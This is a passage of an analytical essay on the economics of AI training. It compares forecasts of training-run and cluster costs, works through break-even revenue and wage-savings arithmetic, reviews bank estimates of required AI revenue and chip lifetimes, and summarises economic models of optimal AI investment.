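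The boldest forecast came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter forecast the cost of building the largest training cluster rather than the cost of renting one for a single run. Aschenbrenner thought this was the better measure because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. The cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in about 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and over $1 trillion in 2030, when it would need more than a fifth of American electricity.

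Aschenbrenner separately forecast that total AI investment worldwide would grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year. He expected it to rise from $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026, pass $1 trillion in 2027 and reach $8 trillion in 2030.

| Forecast | What it measures | Forecast value | Known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023, plain trend | Final run | $96 million in mid-2025 | $490 million |
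| Epoch AI, 2023, adjusted | Final run | $380 million in 2025 | $490 million |
| *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* | Final run | $1 billion by the start of 2027 | No public run at $1 billion |
| Cotra, 2020 | Final run | $1 billion by 2025 | $490 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest experiment | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $40 million already in 2022 |
| Amodei, 2023 | Cost of a model | $10 billion by 2025 | $490 million for a final run |
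| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest cluster | Tens of billions of dollars in 2026 | Roughly $75 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | All AI investment | $500 billion in 2026 | Close to $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast has held up so far. He predicted that the largest site in 2026 would contain the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million. (The $75 billion in the table assumes that Colossus 2 cost as much per unit of computing as New Carlisle, which probably overstates its cost.) Growth after that looks slightly slower than he forecast. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with about 5 million at Aschenbrenner's growth rate.

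Even Aschenbrenner's forecast of total investment for 2026 was too low. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital expenditure by the large cloud companies alone at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Such projections can be very accurate over short periods. In February, Epoch AI forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and actual spending was $156.1 billion.

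AI revenue seems to have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner hoped. The essay suggested, partly by extrapolating OpenAI's growth, that a company like Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reached an annual rate of just over $40 billion by August. This comparison is only an indirect check, but it suggests that investors did not wait for the revenue that Aschenbrenner expected to attract them.

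Total AI investment has exceeded one of the boldest forecasts, but final training runs have cost far less than Amodei suggested. A trillion dollars of yearly investment is therefore weak evidence that a hundred-billion-dollar training run will happen soon.

### Why growth may slow before the money runs out

All these extrapolations assume that spending grows smoothly until it meets a limit. Epoch AI has argued that it will bend earlier, because larger projects take longer. Its estimates of the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the result, rise with the amount that a developer invests in computing:

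| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

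Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, when they don't know what the larger models will earn. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to reach customers, and then decide about the next one. Longer lead times slow each step. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing when Epoch AI made this argument, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Allowing for lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035.

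The size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow by only four months with each tenfold increase. xAI built the first Colossus site in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years, and a government that treated AI as an emergency could probably shorten the schedule further. Investors might also learn to predict a model's earnings from tests, so they would not need to wait for sales. Because the argument applies to a developer's whole stock of computing, final training runs could keep growing for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

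The leading developers have not slowed their spending so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders committed tens of billions of dollars to Anthropic's data centres before its revenue took off, so they were less cautious than assumed in the argument. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions made in 2024. If investors lost confidence today, the effect on the size of clusters might not be visible until 2028.

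Training runs may also stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A developer can't keep extending its runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later will have better chips and methods. Once runs stop lengthening, perhaps after 2027, developers will have to buy more chips or accept slower growth in computation. A developer may also delay a run for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

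The AI industry has less room to grow than a single training run does. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Since each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year, this implies spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate from $1 trillion, it would pass $3 trillion, nearly a tenth of American GDP, in a little over two years. Final training runs could keep growing after total investment levelled off, but only by taking computing away from experiments and paying customers.

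## How much language work must be automated to repay the cost

Whether investors should fund a very large training project depends on how much annual revenue the model would have to generate to repay them, and how much paid work it would have to do to generate that revenue. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are close to guesses.

### Break-even revenue

The calculation works like a mortgage, in which equal yearly payments cover both the loan and the interest:

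*yearly payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)*

*break-even revenue = yearly payment ÷ gross margin*

Here r is the yearly return investors require, and L is the number of years the investment earns money. The fraction that multiplies the investment is the capital recovery factor. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

Suppose a developer spends $100 billion to make a model, investors want a 15% annual return, and the model earns money for three years. The capital recovery factor is 0.438, so the model has to bring in $43.8 billion a year after direct costs. With a gross margin of 50%, that requires sales of about $88 billion a year, roughly twice OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026.

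Customers will pay for the model only if it saves them more than it costs. If the seller captures a fifth of the wages its customers save, the model must save them about $440 billion in wages each year to repay the investment.

The formula assumes that sales start immediately and stay level. If the developer spends the money two years before the first sale, the required sales rise by about a third, to $116 billion. The $100 billion must exclude the computers that serve customers, because the gross margin already allows for their cost. If one cluster does both training and inference, using a 50% margin would count the cost of some of its chips twice.

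### What employers pay for language work

American employers pay about $10.8 trillion a year in wages, based on the job numbers and average pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table shows total wages, calculated as jobs times average pay, for the occupations that work mostly with text, speech or code. The number of customer service jobs comes from WageDex, and the office work figures, which are a year older, come from Salary by Occupation's *Office and Administrative Support Occupations*. Both sites republish official data.

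| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 18.2 million | $50,160 | $914 billion |
| – of which customer service representatives | 2.6 million | $46,590 | $121 billion |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 million | $120,080 | $632 billion |
| – of which software developers | 1.7 million | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 million | $95,230 | $1.0 trillion |
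| All three groups | 34 million | about $75,000 | $2.5 trillion |

The $440 billion in the example is about 17% of the pay of these three groups. It is also more than all American customer service representatives and software developers earn combined. If AI did every American customer service job on the same terms, it would repay an investment of only about $28 billion.

The three groups roughly approximate language work. They include receptionists and mail clerks, who do more than handle text, and leave out lawyers, teachers and managers, who spend much of their time working with text. The official figures also omit benefits and the self-employed. *The amount that's been bet on AI*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, adds about 45% for benefits and employer taxes. That would raise the $2.5 trillion to $3.7 trillion and lower the required share to 12%. AI developers also sell abroad,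 so their market is larger than any American total.

To pay for itself, a final training run at today's cost of about $500 million would have to save its customers $2.2 billion a year in wages, less than 2% of what customer service representatives earn. A $320 billion run, equal to 1% of American GDP, would have to save them $1.4 trillion a year, more than half the pay of all three groups.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

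| Change to the $100 billion example | Sales needed each year | Wages saved each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88 billion | $440 billion |
| One-year life | $230 billion | $1.15 trillion |
| Five-year life | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| 30% gross margin | $146 billion | $730 billion |
| 70% gross margin | $63 billion | $310 billion |
| Seller captures a tenth | $88 billion | $880 billion |
| Seller captures a third | $88 billion | $260 billion |
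| Five years, 70% margin, a third captured | $43 billion | $130 billion |
| Two years, 30% margin, a tenth captured | $205 billion | $2.05 trillion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 16, and neither is absurd. The required return matters less. Investors who only wanted their money back would need sales of $67 billion a year, and those who wanted a 30% return would need $110 billion.

Three years is probably generous for a single model, since developers tend to replace their models within about a year. But much of the $100 billion would be spent finding out what works, and that knowledge carries over to the next model.

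The share of the savings that the seller captures is the hardest number to estimate. *The amount that's been bet on AI* assumes one third, which it describes as generous by historical standards. It cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. At that share, customers in the example would have to save $4 trillion in wages a year. This overstates the savings needed, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, while the seller's share in the example must also cover the cost of serving customers and the 15% return. The essay also cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues. The median innovation returned 25% a year to the innovator and 56% to society as a whole, which suggests that innovators can sometimes keep a substantial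 share.

### Two estimates from 2020

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 prompted some of the first attempts to compare the cost of much larger language models with the value of their work. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) argued that companies could already afford training runs costing $1 billion. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and a similar amount on capital expenditure. Jones thought projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 might follow within months, once executives stopped treating language models as speculative research.

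Jones also checked whether such models would be too expensive to use. Jones calculated from OpenAI's published figures for electricity use that GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar. A project 1,000 times larger would raise the price to $2 a page, which Jones still considered very cheap compared with a human writer.

That estimate assumes the cost of writing a page rises as fast as the cost of training. In practice, a developer uses part of the extra computation to train on more data, so the model grows more slowly. Under the scaling laws researchers used at the time, 1,000 times more training computation meant a model only about 50 times larger, which would write a page for about 10 cents.

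*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) examines how much larger a model would have to be to do useful work. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of language benchmarks, such as translating, answering questions about a passage and choosing a sensible ending for a story. Finnveden plotted the scores against how well each model predicted the next word, and used the scaling laws to estimate the computation needed for better predictions. Finnveden then extended the trends to estimate the cost of near-perfect scores on almost all the benchmarks.

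At 2020 prices, Finnveden thought a developer would more likely than not reach such scores by spending $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software would probably cut this to $10–100 billion, even after allowing for a possible data shortage, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware would cut it further, to $1–10 billion. Finnveden expected this to be more than enough to automate customer service, telemarketing, and the work of personal and research assistants, including routine programming. It would probably not be enough to automate most of the economy.

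This estimate also depended on running costs. Finnveden expected the model to cost less than one cent per word it read or wrote, if better hardware and algorithms cut inference costs at least tenfold. One cent a word is about what an employer pays someone who earns $10 an hour and reads or writes 15 words a minute. Freelance writers charged 3 to 30 cents a word.

Jones was roughly right about the cost of scaling up but wrong about the timing. Grok 4 used more than a thousand times GPT-3's training compute for about half of Jones's $1 billion, but it came five years after GPT-3. Jones conceded within nine months that events had fallen well short of the essay. The price of a page fell far below $2. xAI launched Grok 4 at $15 per million output tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about a cent for a 500-word page, or more if the model reasons at length first.

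Finnveden's extrapolation greatly overestimated the cost of high benchmark scores. GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million, or 4% of the $1 billion at the bottom of the range. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, the story-ending test, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Some of the other benchmarks were harder.

Automation has been slower than Finnveden expected from such scores. American employers still had 2.6 million customer service representatives in May 2025. Their median pay had risen 29% since 2019, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation, according to WageDex. The official survey combines answers collected over three years, so it is slow to show change. Finnveden had also warned that adoption could take years after the technology was ready.

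### Reliability and competition

In a comment on Finnveden's post, a researcher in language processing argued that benchmarks test whether a model gives the expected answer, whereas an employee also has to follow rules, give reasons and take responsibility for mistakes. A journalist, for example, decides what is newsworthy, finds sources and judges which of them to trust. Rewriting information that others have published is a small part of the job, and software could largely do it already. The researcher added that matching human scores on a benchmark may mean little, because the people who set the human score often disagreed about ambiguous questions.

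Finnveden replied that industry has automated much work with machines that cannot be held responsible. An error rate of 0.1–1% rules out a self-driving car but seems acceptable for ordering cheap goods. Many benchmarks also use questions chosen for their difficulty, so a score of 90% might correspond to 99% in ordinary use. Connecting a model to other software seemed to require less than a year of engineering work, once the model could understand ambiguous requests.

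Both arguments seem partly right. Companies buy models that make mistakes, but they often pay someone to check the results, which reduces the wages they save. If checking takes 30% as long as doing the work, AI has to take on about $630 billion of work to save the $440 billion in the example. Experiments can measure how much time AI saves after accounting for checking, which benchmark scores cannot show.

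Jones also argued that if many companies train similar models, competition will push their profits towards zero, and none of them will have much reason to spend $1 billion on the next one. Trained models have no patent protection, unlike the drugs that pharmaceutical companies develop. Jones doubted that this would matter while so much human work was left to replace, but expected competition to become the main limit on the way to a $1 trillion project.

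Competition puts pressure on prices, but so far it has not stopped investment, and leading developers' revenue has grown quickly. According to *The amount that's been bet on AI*, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the best models and sell for a twentieth of the price. A customer willing to wait can therefore avoid paying most of the cost of training. In the formula, this competition shortens the life of the investment and lowers the captured share. Cutting the life to one year and the share to a tenth raises the required wage savings from $440 billion to $2.3 trillion.

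### Estimates for the whole industry

Banks and investors have made similar calculations for all the data centres that the large cloud companies are building, both for training and for inference.

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs strategists led by Ryan Hammond estimated that the five largest American cloud companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even (reported in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*, 2026). They judged that AI revenue was still below that level, though rising fast, and expected the companies to spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

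Another Goldman team published a higher figure the same month. It covers six companies (the same five and SpaceX, which owns xAI), and asks what they must earn from 2028 to 2030 to make a 15% return on the $1.73 trillion they are spending on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. The answer is $1.42 trillion over the three years, as Zhang, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Zhao, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, gives the steps:

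- About 70% of the money buys chips, servers and networks, which Goldman expects to last five years. The rest buys land and buildings, with a life of 15 years. Together they lose $276 billion of value a year.
- A 15% return on one year's average spending of $863 billion is about $130 billion after tax, or $164 billion before tax.
- Electricity, staff and maintenance cost $836 million a year for each gigawatt. At $42 billion to build a gigawatt, the money buys about 41 gigawatts, so running them costs about $34 billion.

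These add up to about $475 billion a year. Goldman applies the 15% to one year's spending, although the companies will have spent two years' worth. Applying it to the full $1.73 trillion would raise the requirement to about $640 billion, but that would be too strict because part of the equipment will have lost its value by 2028–30. The mortgage formula, with 15% before tax and the same lifetimes, gives about $480 billion including running costs, so Goldman's shortcut seems reasonable.

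Goldman's two figures seem to differ mostly because of the required return. With a return of zero, the second method gives a little over $900 billion for the three years, or about $300 billion a year.

Neither figure includes the $4.14 trillion that Goldman expects the six companies to spend from 2028 to 2030. At the same ratio of revenue to spending, repaying that would take a further $1.1 trillion in revenue a year. Zhao adds that the calculation leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments not yet on the companies' balance sheets.

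Goldman's main evidence that the companies can reach its target is their order books. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of contracted cloud business in mid-2026, and Goldman calculates that they need $1.0 trillion over 2028–30. But a few AI developers account for a large share of these contracts, and they can pay only if investors keep funding them or their own customers spend enough. The contracts therefore shift much of the risk to the developers but don't remove it.

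An estimate of the revenue needed depends on whose revenue it counts. A cloud company rents computers to a developer, which sells a model to a software company, which sells an application to an employer. Hammond's team estimated that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the cloud companies to earn strong returns and the application companies to earn high margins. By comparison, the world will spend about $1.5 trillion on all software in 2026.

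*The amount that's been bet on AI* gives a higher figure for the cloud companies. It estimates that the $2.45 trillion the five companies are spending from 2024 to 2027 will leave them with equipment worth $1.67 trillion at the end. To earn a 15% return on equipment that loses 25% of its value each year, they would need about $670 billion a year on top of their operating costs. With an 8% return and a 15% loss of value, the figure falls to $480–500 billion.

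The essay overstates AI spending by counting all of the companies' capital expenditure. Wachter and Wachter show that the same companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, on things such as warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. If that spending had continued at that level, it would account for a quarter of the $2.45 trillion. But totals for the largest American companies also miss some AI spending, because they leave out private and Asian firms, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out.

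Three other well-known estimates of the required revenue use different methods. In 2024 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia doubled Nvidia's yearly sales to include the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result to give the companies using the chips a 50% margin. His total of $600 billion did not account for chips lasting more than a year or for a required return. JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion a year indefinitely to earn 10% on its investment up to 2030. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030, based on the revenue companies normally need to sustain $500 billion of yearly capital expenditure.

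| Estimate | Revenue needed each year | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman, Hammond's team | $300 billion | Cloud companies' costs, with no return |
| Goldman, second team | about $475 billion | Two years' spending, with a 15% return |
| Sequoia | $600 billion | One year's chips and data centres, with a 50% margin for their users |
| JPMorgan | $650 billion | Investment up to 2030, with a 10% return |
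| *The amount that's been bet on AI* | $670 billion after operating costs | Four years' spending, with a 15% return |
| Goldman, Hammond's team | $1 trillion | Strong returns for cloud companies and high margins for application companies |
| Bain | $2 trillion | A normal ratio of investment to revenue |

Most of the firms behind these estimates have something to gain from the boom. Goldman and JPMorgan earn fees when technology companies sell shares and bonds. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap computing even if the companies that built the data centres lose money. Bain sells advice to companies adopting AI. These interests do not all push the estimates in the same direction, since Bain's is the highest and Goldman's the lowest. The conclusions that accompany the numbers warrant more caution than the numbers themselves. Goldman, for instance, presents its $1.42 trillion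 as an answer to investors who fear negative returns.

### How long chips last

How long the chips last affects all of these estimates that spread the cost over several years. If the chips in Goldman's second estimate lasted three years instead of five, the companies would need about $640 billion a year instead of $475 billion. If they lasted seven years, the companies would need about $405 billion a year.

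In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026), who work for Goldman, say the useful life of chips affects the scale of AI investment more than any other variable. In their baseline, companies spend $5.1 trillion on AI computing from 2026 to 2031. The chips in use in 2028 would lose $655 billion of value that year if their useful life is three years, or $281 billion if it is seven.

The main argument for assuming a short chip life is that chips improve quickly. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and an old chip that still works earns less once customers can rent a better one. The owner may then have to write off the old chip's remaining value all at once.

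However, the owner can move old chips to less demanding work, such as answering simple queries or generating training data. Lee and Greenbaum report that rents for two older Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, though the current shortage of computing may be keeping these rents high. According to Zhang, Amazon told investors that its servers repay their cost in about three years and last five or six. SpaceX claimed to recover its spending on AI computing in about one year. Companies have a reason to estimate long useful lives, because spreading the cost over more years raises the profit they report now.

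The required earnings depend on how long chips last and also on how quickly their earnings fall. Suppose $100 billion of chips last five years and investors want a 15% annual return. If earnings stay level, the chips must earn $30 billion a year after running costs. If earnings fall by a third each year, in step with the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, the chips must earn $51 billion in the first year and only $10 billion in the fifth. That first-year figure is higher than the yearly amount needed from chips that last three years with level earnings.

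A five-year useful life for chips seems a fair assumption while computing is scarce. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented chips brings in about $23 billion a year, roughly twice what Goldman's target requires, so current prices leave a large margin. If supply catches up with demand, older chips will probably lose their value first, and the three-year figures will be more accurate.

Buildings may not last as long as their owners expect either. Some data centres designed less than two years ago already lack the power and cooling that the next chips need, according to Lee and Greenbaum.

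### From industry revenue to wages

If users spent $1 trillion a year on AI applications, and this were a fifth of the wages they saved, the savings would be $5 trillion a year. That is twice the total pay of the three language-heavy groups in the United States, and nearly half of all American wages. If users spent a third of their savings on the applications instead, the savings would be $3 trillion a year.

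*The amount that's been bet on AI* makes a similar comparison for a broader class of work. It estimates that AI could help with 59% of American labour, worth about $8.5 trillion a year. The cloud companies' $670 billion is about 8% of that. If they capture a third of the savings, AI would have to save about 24% of the cost of this work, which the essay describes as an enormous change to expect within four years.

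Both calculations overstate the American work that AI would have to replace, because much of the revenue would come from other countries and some would not come from saved wages. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* describes an opportunity of more than $1 trillion, made up of about $500 billion in cloud services, $400 billion in advertising and over $200 billion in subscriptions. Better-targeted advertisements bring in money without replacing anyone's work. Some customers will also buy work they would never have paid a person to do, such as translating every document in an archive.

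If advertising and new kinds of work supplied half of the $1 trillion, and foreign customers supplied half of the rest, American employers would spend the remaining $250 billion on replacing paid work. If that spending equaled one fifth of the wages it saved, employers would have to save $1.25 trillion in wages a year. That is about half the pay of the three groups, compared with 17% for the $100 billion project.

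## Economic models of how much to invest

How large an AI training project should be depends on how much a model improves when its developer spends more, and on how much more a better model earns. Break-even arithmetic can't answer this, because it only gives the sales that a project of a given size needs. Several economists and AI researchers have built formal economic models in which spending raises capability, capability raises output or revenue, and the extra money can pay for more spending. An investor should keep spending until one more dollar would bring back only a dollar of benefit.

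Estimates of how much to invest range from a quarter of the world's output to a fraction of one company's sales, largely because the models include benefits to different people.

### The best investment for society as a whole

The most detailed model is *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. It covers the world economy and follows money through four steps.

Investment first turns into effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the FLOP needed for a given result, each FLOP counts as two. The stock changes like this:

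*change in effective compute = software gains on the whole stock − chips lost to wear and obsolescence + new chips*

About 30% of installed chips go out of use each year, and expanding quickly costs extra. Investors can also pay for research into hardware and software, which brings smaller gains as technology nears its physical limits. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only the chips bought afterwards.

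The next step turns effective compute into automation. The model ranks all the tasks in the economy by difficulty and uses two numbers. One is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task. The other, the "FLOP gap", is the number of orders of magnitude between the point where AI starts to automate a noticeable share of work and the point where it can do everything. Between those points:

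*share of tasks automated = 1 − log₁₀(compute for full automation ÷ compute so far) ÷ FLOP gap*

Ignoring the small share of tasks that AI automates at the start, each tenfold increase in compute automates another eighth of all tasks if the gap is eight orders of magnitude, or another quarter if it is four. Letting a model work longer on each task, which uses more inference compute, can partly replace training. In one of the paper's examples, a hundredfold increase in inference compute extends a model's abilities as far as a tenfold larger training run would. Beyond some point, extending them further requires a larger training run.

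Automation then raises output. "Digital workers", which run on the computing power left over from training, join human workers on the automated tasks. But tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. At the model's default setting, unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, and on 50% of tasks 5.8-fold, provided the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks. If nobody could change tasks, the increases would be 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold.

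Finally, the economy divides its output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital such as buildings. Higher output leaves more for chips, and the cycle starts again.

An imaginary planner makes all these choices to give the average household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is about 24% of world output and about 25 times what the industry spends now. Epoch AI's post announcing the model, *GATE* (2025), puts the figure at nearly $20 trillion a year. Most of this spending comes well before AI produces much of value.

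The figure is so large mainly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, having it six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion, before subtracting the cost of running it. Even a very expensive project therefore looks worthwhile if it makes such AI arrive sooner.

Few people take the model's numbers literally. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were just as incredulous. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as qualitative.

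Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. They first assumed that developers get only part of the benefit of their research, because others can copy it. This barely changed the model's investment figure for 2025. They then added investors who believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes reduced investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

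Despite the first of these results, the share of the gain that a developer can keep may still matter, because the adjustment lowers only the perceived return on research into chips and algorithms. When the planner buys chips, it still counts the full benefit to society, whereas a company would count only what its customers pay. If sellers captured a fifth of the wages saved, as in the earlier break-even example, automating six months earlier would bring them at most $5 trillion instead of $25 trillion, and competition would probably reduce that further. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, pointed out that it does not present the planner's solution as an approximation of what a market would do.

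The model also assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, that training data will not run short, and that AI needs no robots to do physical work. But it leaves out AI's contribution to science in general, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI could do. Their conclusion seems reasonable if full automation is possible and fairly near, but it is not evidence that investors would get their money back.

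### The best investment for a company

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) replaces the planner with a profit-maximising company that is the only seller of a language model. The company chooses the number of parameters (n), training tokens (d) and tokens it sells to customers (t).

Each customer has a quality threshold and will pay only for a model that reaches it. Someone who drafts emails may have a low threshold, and a law firm a high one. A better model therefore attracts more customers and sells at a higher price. Quality and costs follow these formulas:

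*quality = the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^α*

*training cost = 6nd ÷ E*

*inference cost = 2nt ÷ E*

E is hardware efficiency, measured in FLOP per dollar. a and b measure how well the training method uses parameters and data. Experiments suggest that α is about 0.3. Because the smaller term determines quality, making the model bigger without adding data is wasteful, so the company increases both together.

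The least certain number is γ, which describes how customers' thresholds are spread out. If γ is −1, the highest price that anyone will pay rises in proportion to quality, but if γ is 0, it rises only with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. Hao and Merrill assume that price never rises faster than quality, which fits the usual rule of diminishing returns. They accept that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might assume otherwise.

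When better chips make training cheaper, the company trains a bigger model. Doubling both the parameters (n) and the data (d) takes four times the computation but raises quality by only 23%, so cost soon outgrows revenue. Hao and Merrill prove that, even when γ is −1, the profit-maximising n and d each grow no faster than E^1.43. Computation is proportional to nd, and the cost of each operation falls as 1/E, so training cost grows no faster than E^1.86. When γ is 0, it grows no faster than E.

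These are upper limits, and the best choice can be far below them. Suppose γ is −1 and inference costs little. A better model then lets the company raise its price and its volume in proportion to quality, so revenue grows with the square of quality, or n^0.6. Training cost grows with n². Profit is highest when the company spends 30% of its sales on training. A company that spends $500 million on training would have sales of about $1.67 billion from the model. If chips then become twice as efficient:

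- The model and its training data both grow 1.64-fold.
- The training run uses 2.7 times as much computation.
- Each operation costs half as much, so the run costs $673 million, an increase of 35%.
- Sales also rise 35%, to $2.24 billion.

The upper limit would have allowed $1.8 billion for the run.

When training data runs out, better chips reduce the amount worth spending instead of increasing it. If only D tokens are available, the best model size is proportional to D, and any extra size is wasted. Computation then grows with D², and cost with D² ÷ E, where E is the efficiency of the chips. In the example, chips that were twice as efficient would cut the cost of the run from $500 million to $250 million. Twice as much data would raise it to $2 billion on the old chips, or $1 billion on the new ones.

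Hao and Merrill compare their limits with recent trends, using Epoch AI's figures that training computation grows fivefold a year, hardware efficiency 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With these figures, optimal training spending could grow up to 7.59-fold a year if γ is −1 and up to 4.11-fold if γ is 0. They conclude that recent growth makes sense only if γ is below about −0.77, meaning that customers' willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. If hardware stopped improving, even a γ of −1 would allow growth of only 4.66-fold a year.

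This comparison needs two corrections. The fivefold figure measures FLOP, while the limits apply to dollars, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Hao and Merrill also treat the threefold gain in algorithms as a threefold rise in a × b, but in their formula for quality, a 39% rise cuts the necessary computation by two-thirds. With both corrections, the limits are about 2.9-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and spending has grown faster than either.

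Developers whose training spending grows faster than the model's limit aren't necessarily spending too much. A company that starts out spending far too little can sensibly grow its spending faster than that until it catches up, and the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars in 2020. The level of spending is a better test than its growth. In the model, a company should spend at most 30% of the revenue left after inference costs on training if γ is −1, and at most 15% if γ is −0.5. If half of OpenAI's roughly $40 billion in annual sales remained after inference costs, the maximum would be $6 billion or $3 billion a year. Both amounts are more than any known final training run has cost, but the model leaves out experiments, failed runs and competitors.

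### When the last gains in accuracy are not worth buying

In GATE, AI can either do a task or not. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets a firm choose how much of a task to automate. The firm can pay for a more accurate system, and its employees do the rest.

Li and colleagues treat each task as a set of decisions, such as whether a part on an assembly line is defective. They gave existing AI models extra training for particular tasks and measured how the cost rose with accuracy. They converted accuracy into working time using entropy, a measure of the uncertainty left for a person to resolve. People take longer over uncertain decisions, so a system that removes more uncertainty saves more time. In their analysis, a firm keeps improving the system until the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves.

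One study models how much to invest in computer vision, which has plenty of data on how performance improves with scale. It covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations and uses a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts on how accurately each task must be done. If every firm pays for its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the savings come from automating part of a task. That percentage of pay rises sharply when many firms share a system.

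A hypothetical example shows why firms stop before automating all of a task. Suppose employers pay $1 billion a year for a task, and a model that cost $10 million does 80% of it. In Hao and Merrill's formula, doubling quality takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so it costs a hundred times as much. If doubling quality halves the remaining work, going from 80% to 90% is a poor investment because it costs $1 billion and saves $100 million a year.

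The answer changes with the amount of work that the model can serve:

| Yearly pay for the work | Saving from 80% to 90% (cost $1 billion) | Saving from 90% to 95% (cost $100 billion) | Saving from 95% to 97.5% (cost $10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million a year | $50 million a year | $25 million a year |
| $50 billion | $5 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year | $1.25 billion a year |
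| $2.5 trillion | $250 billion a year | $125 billion a year | $63 billion a year |

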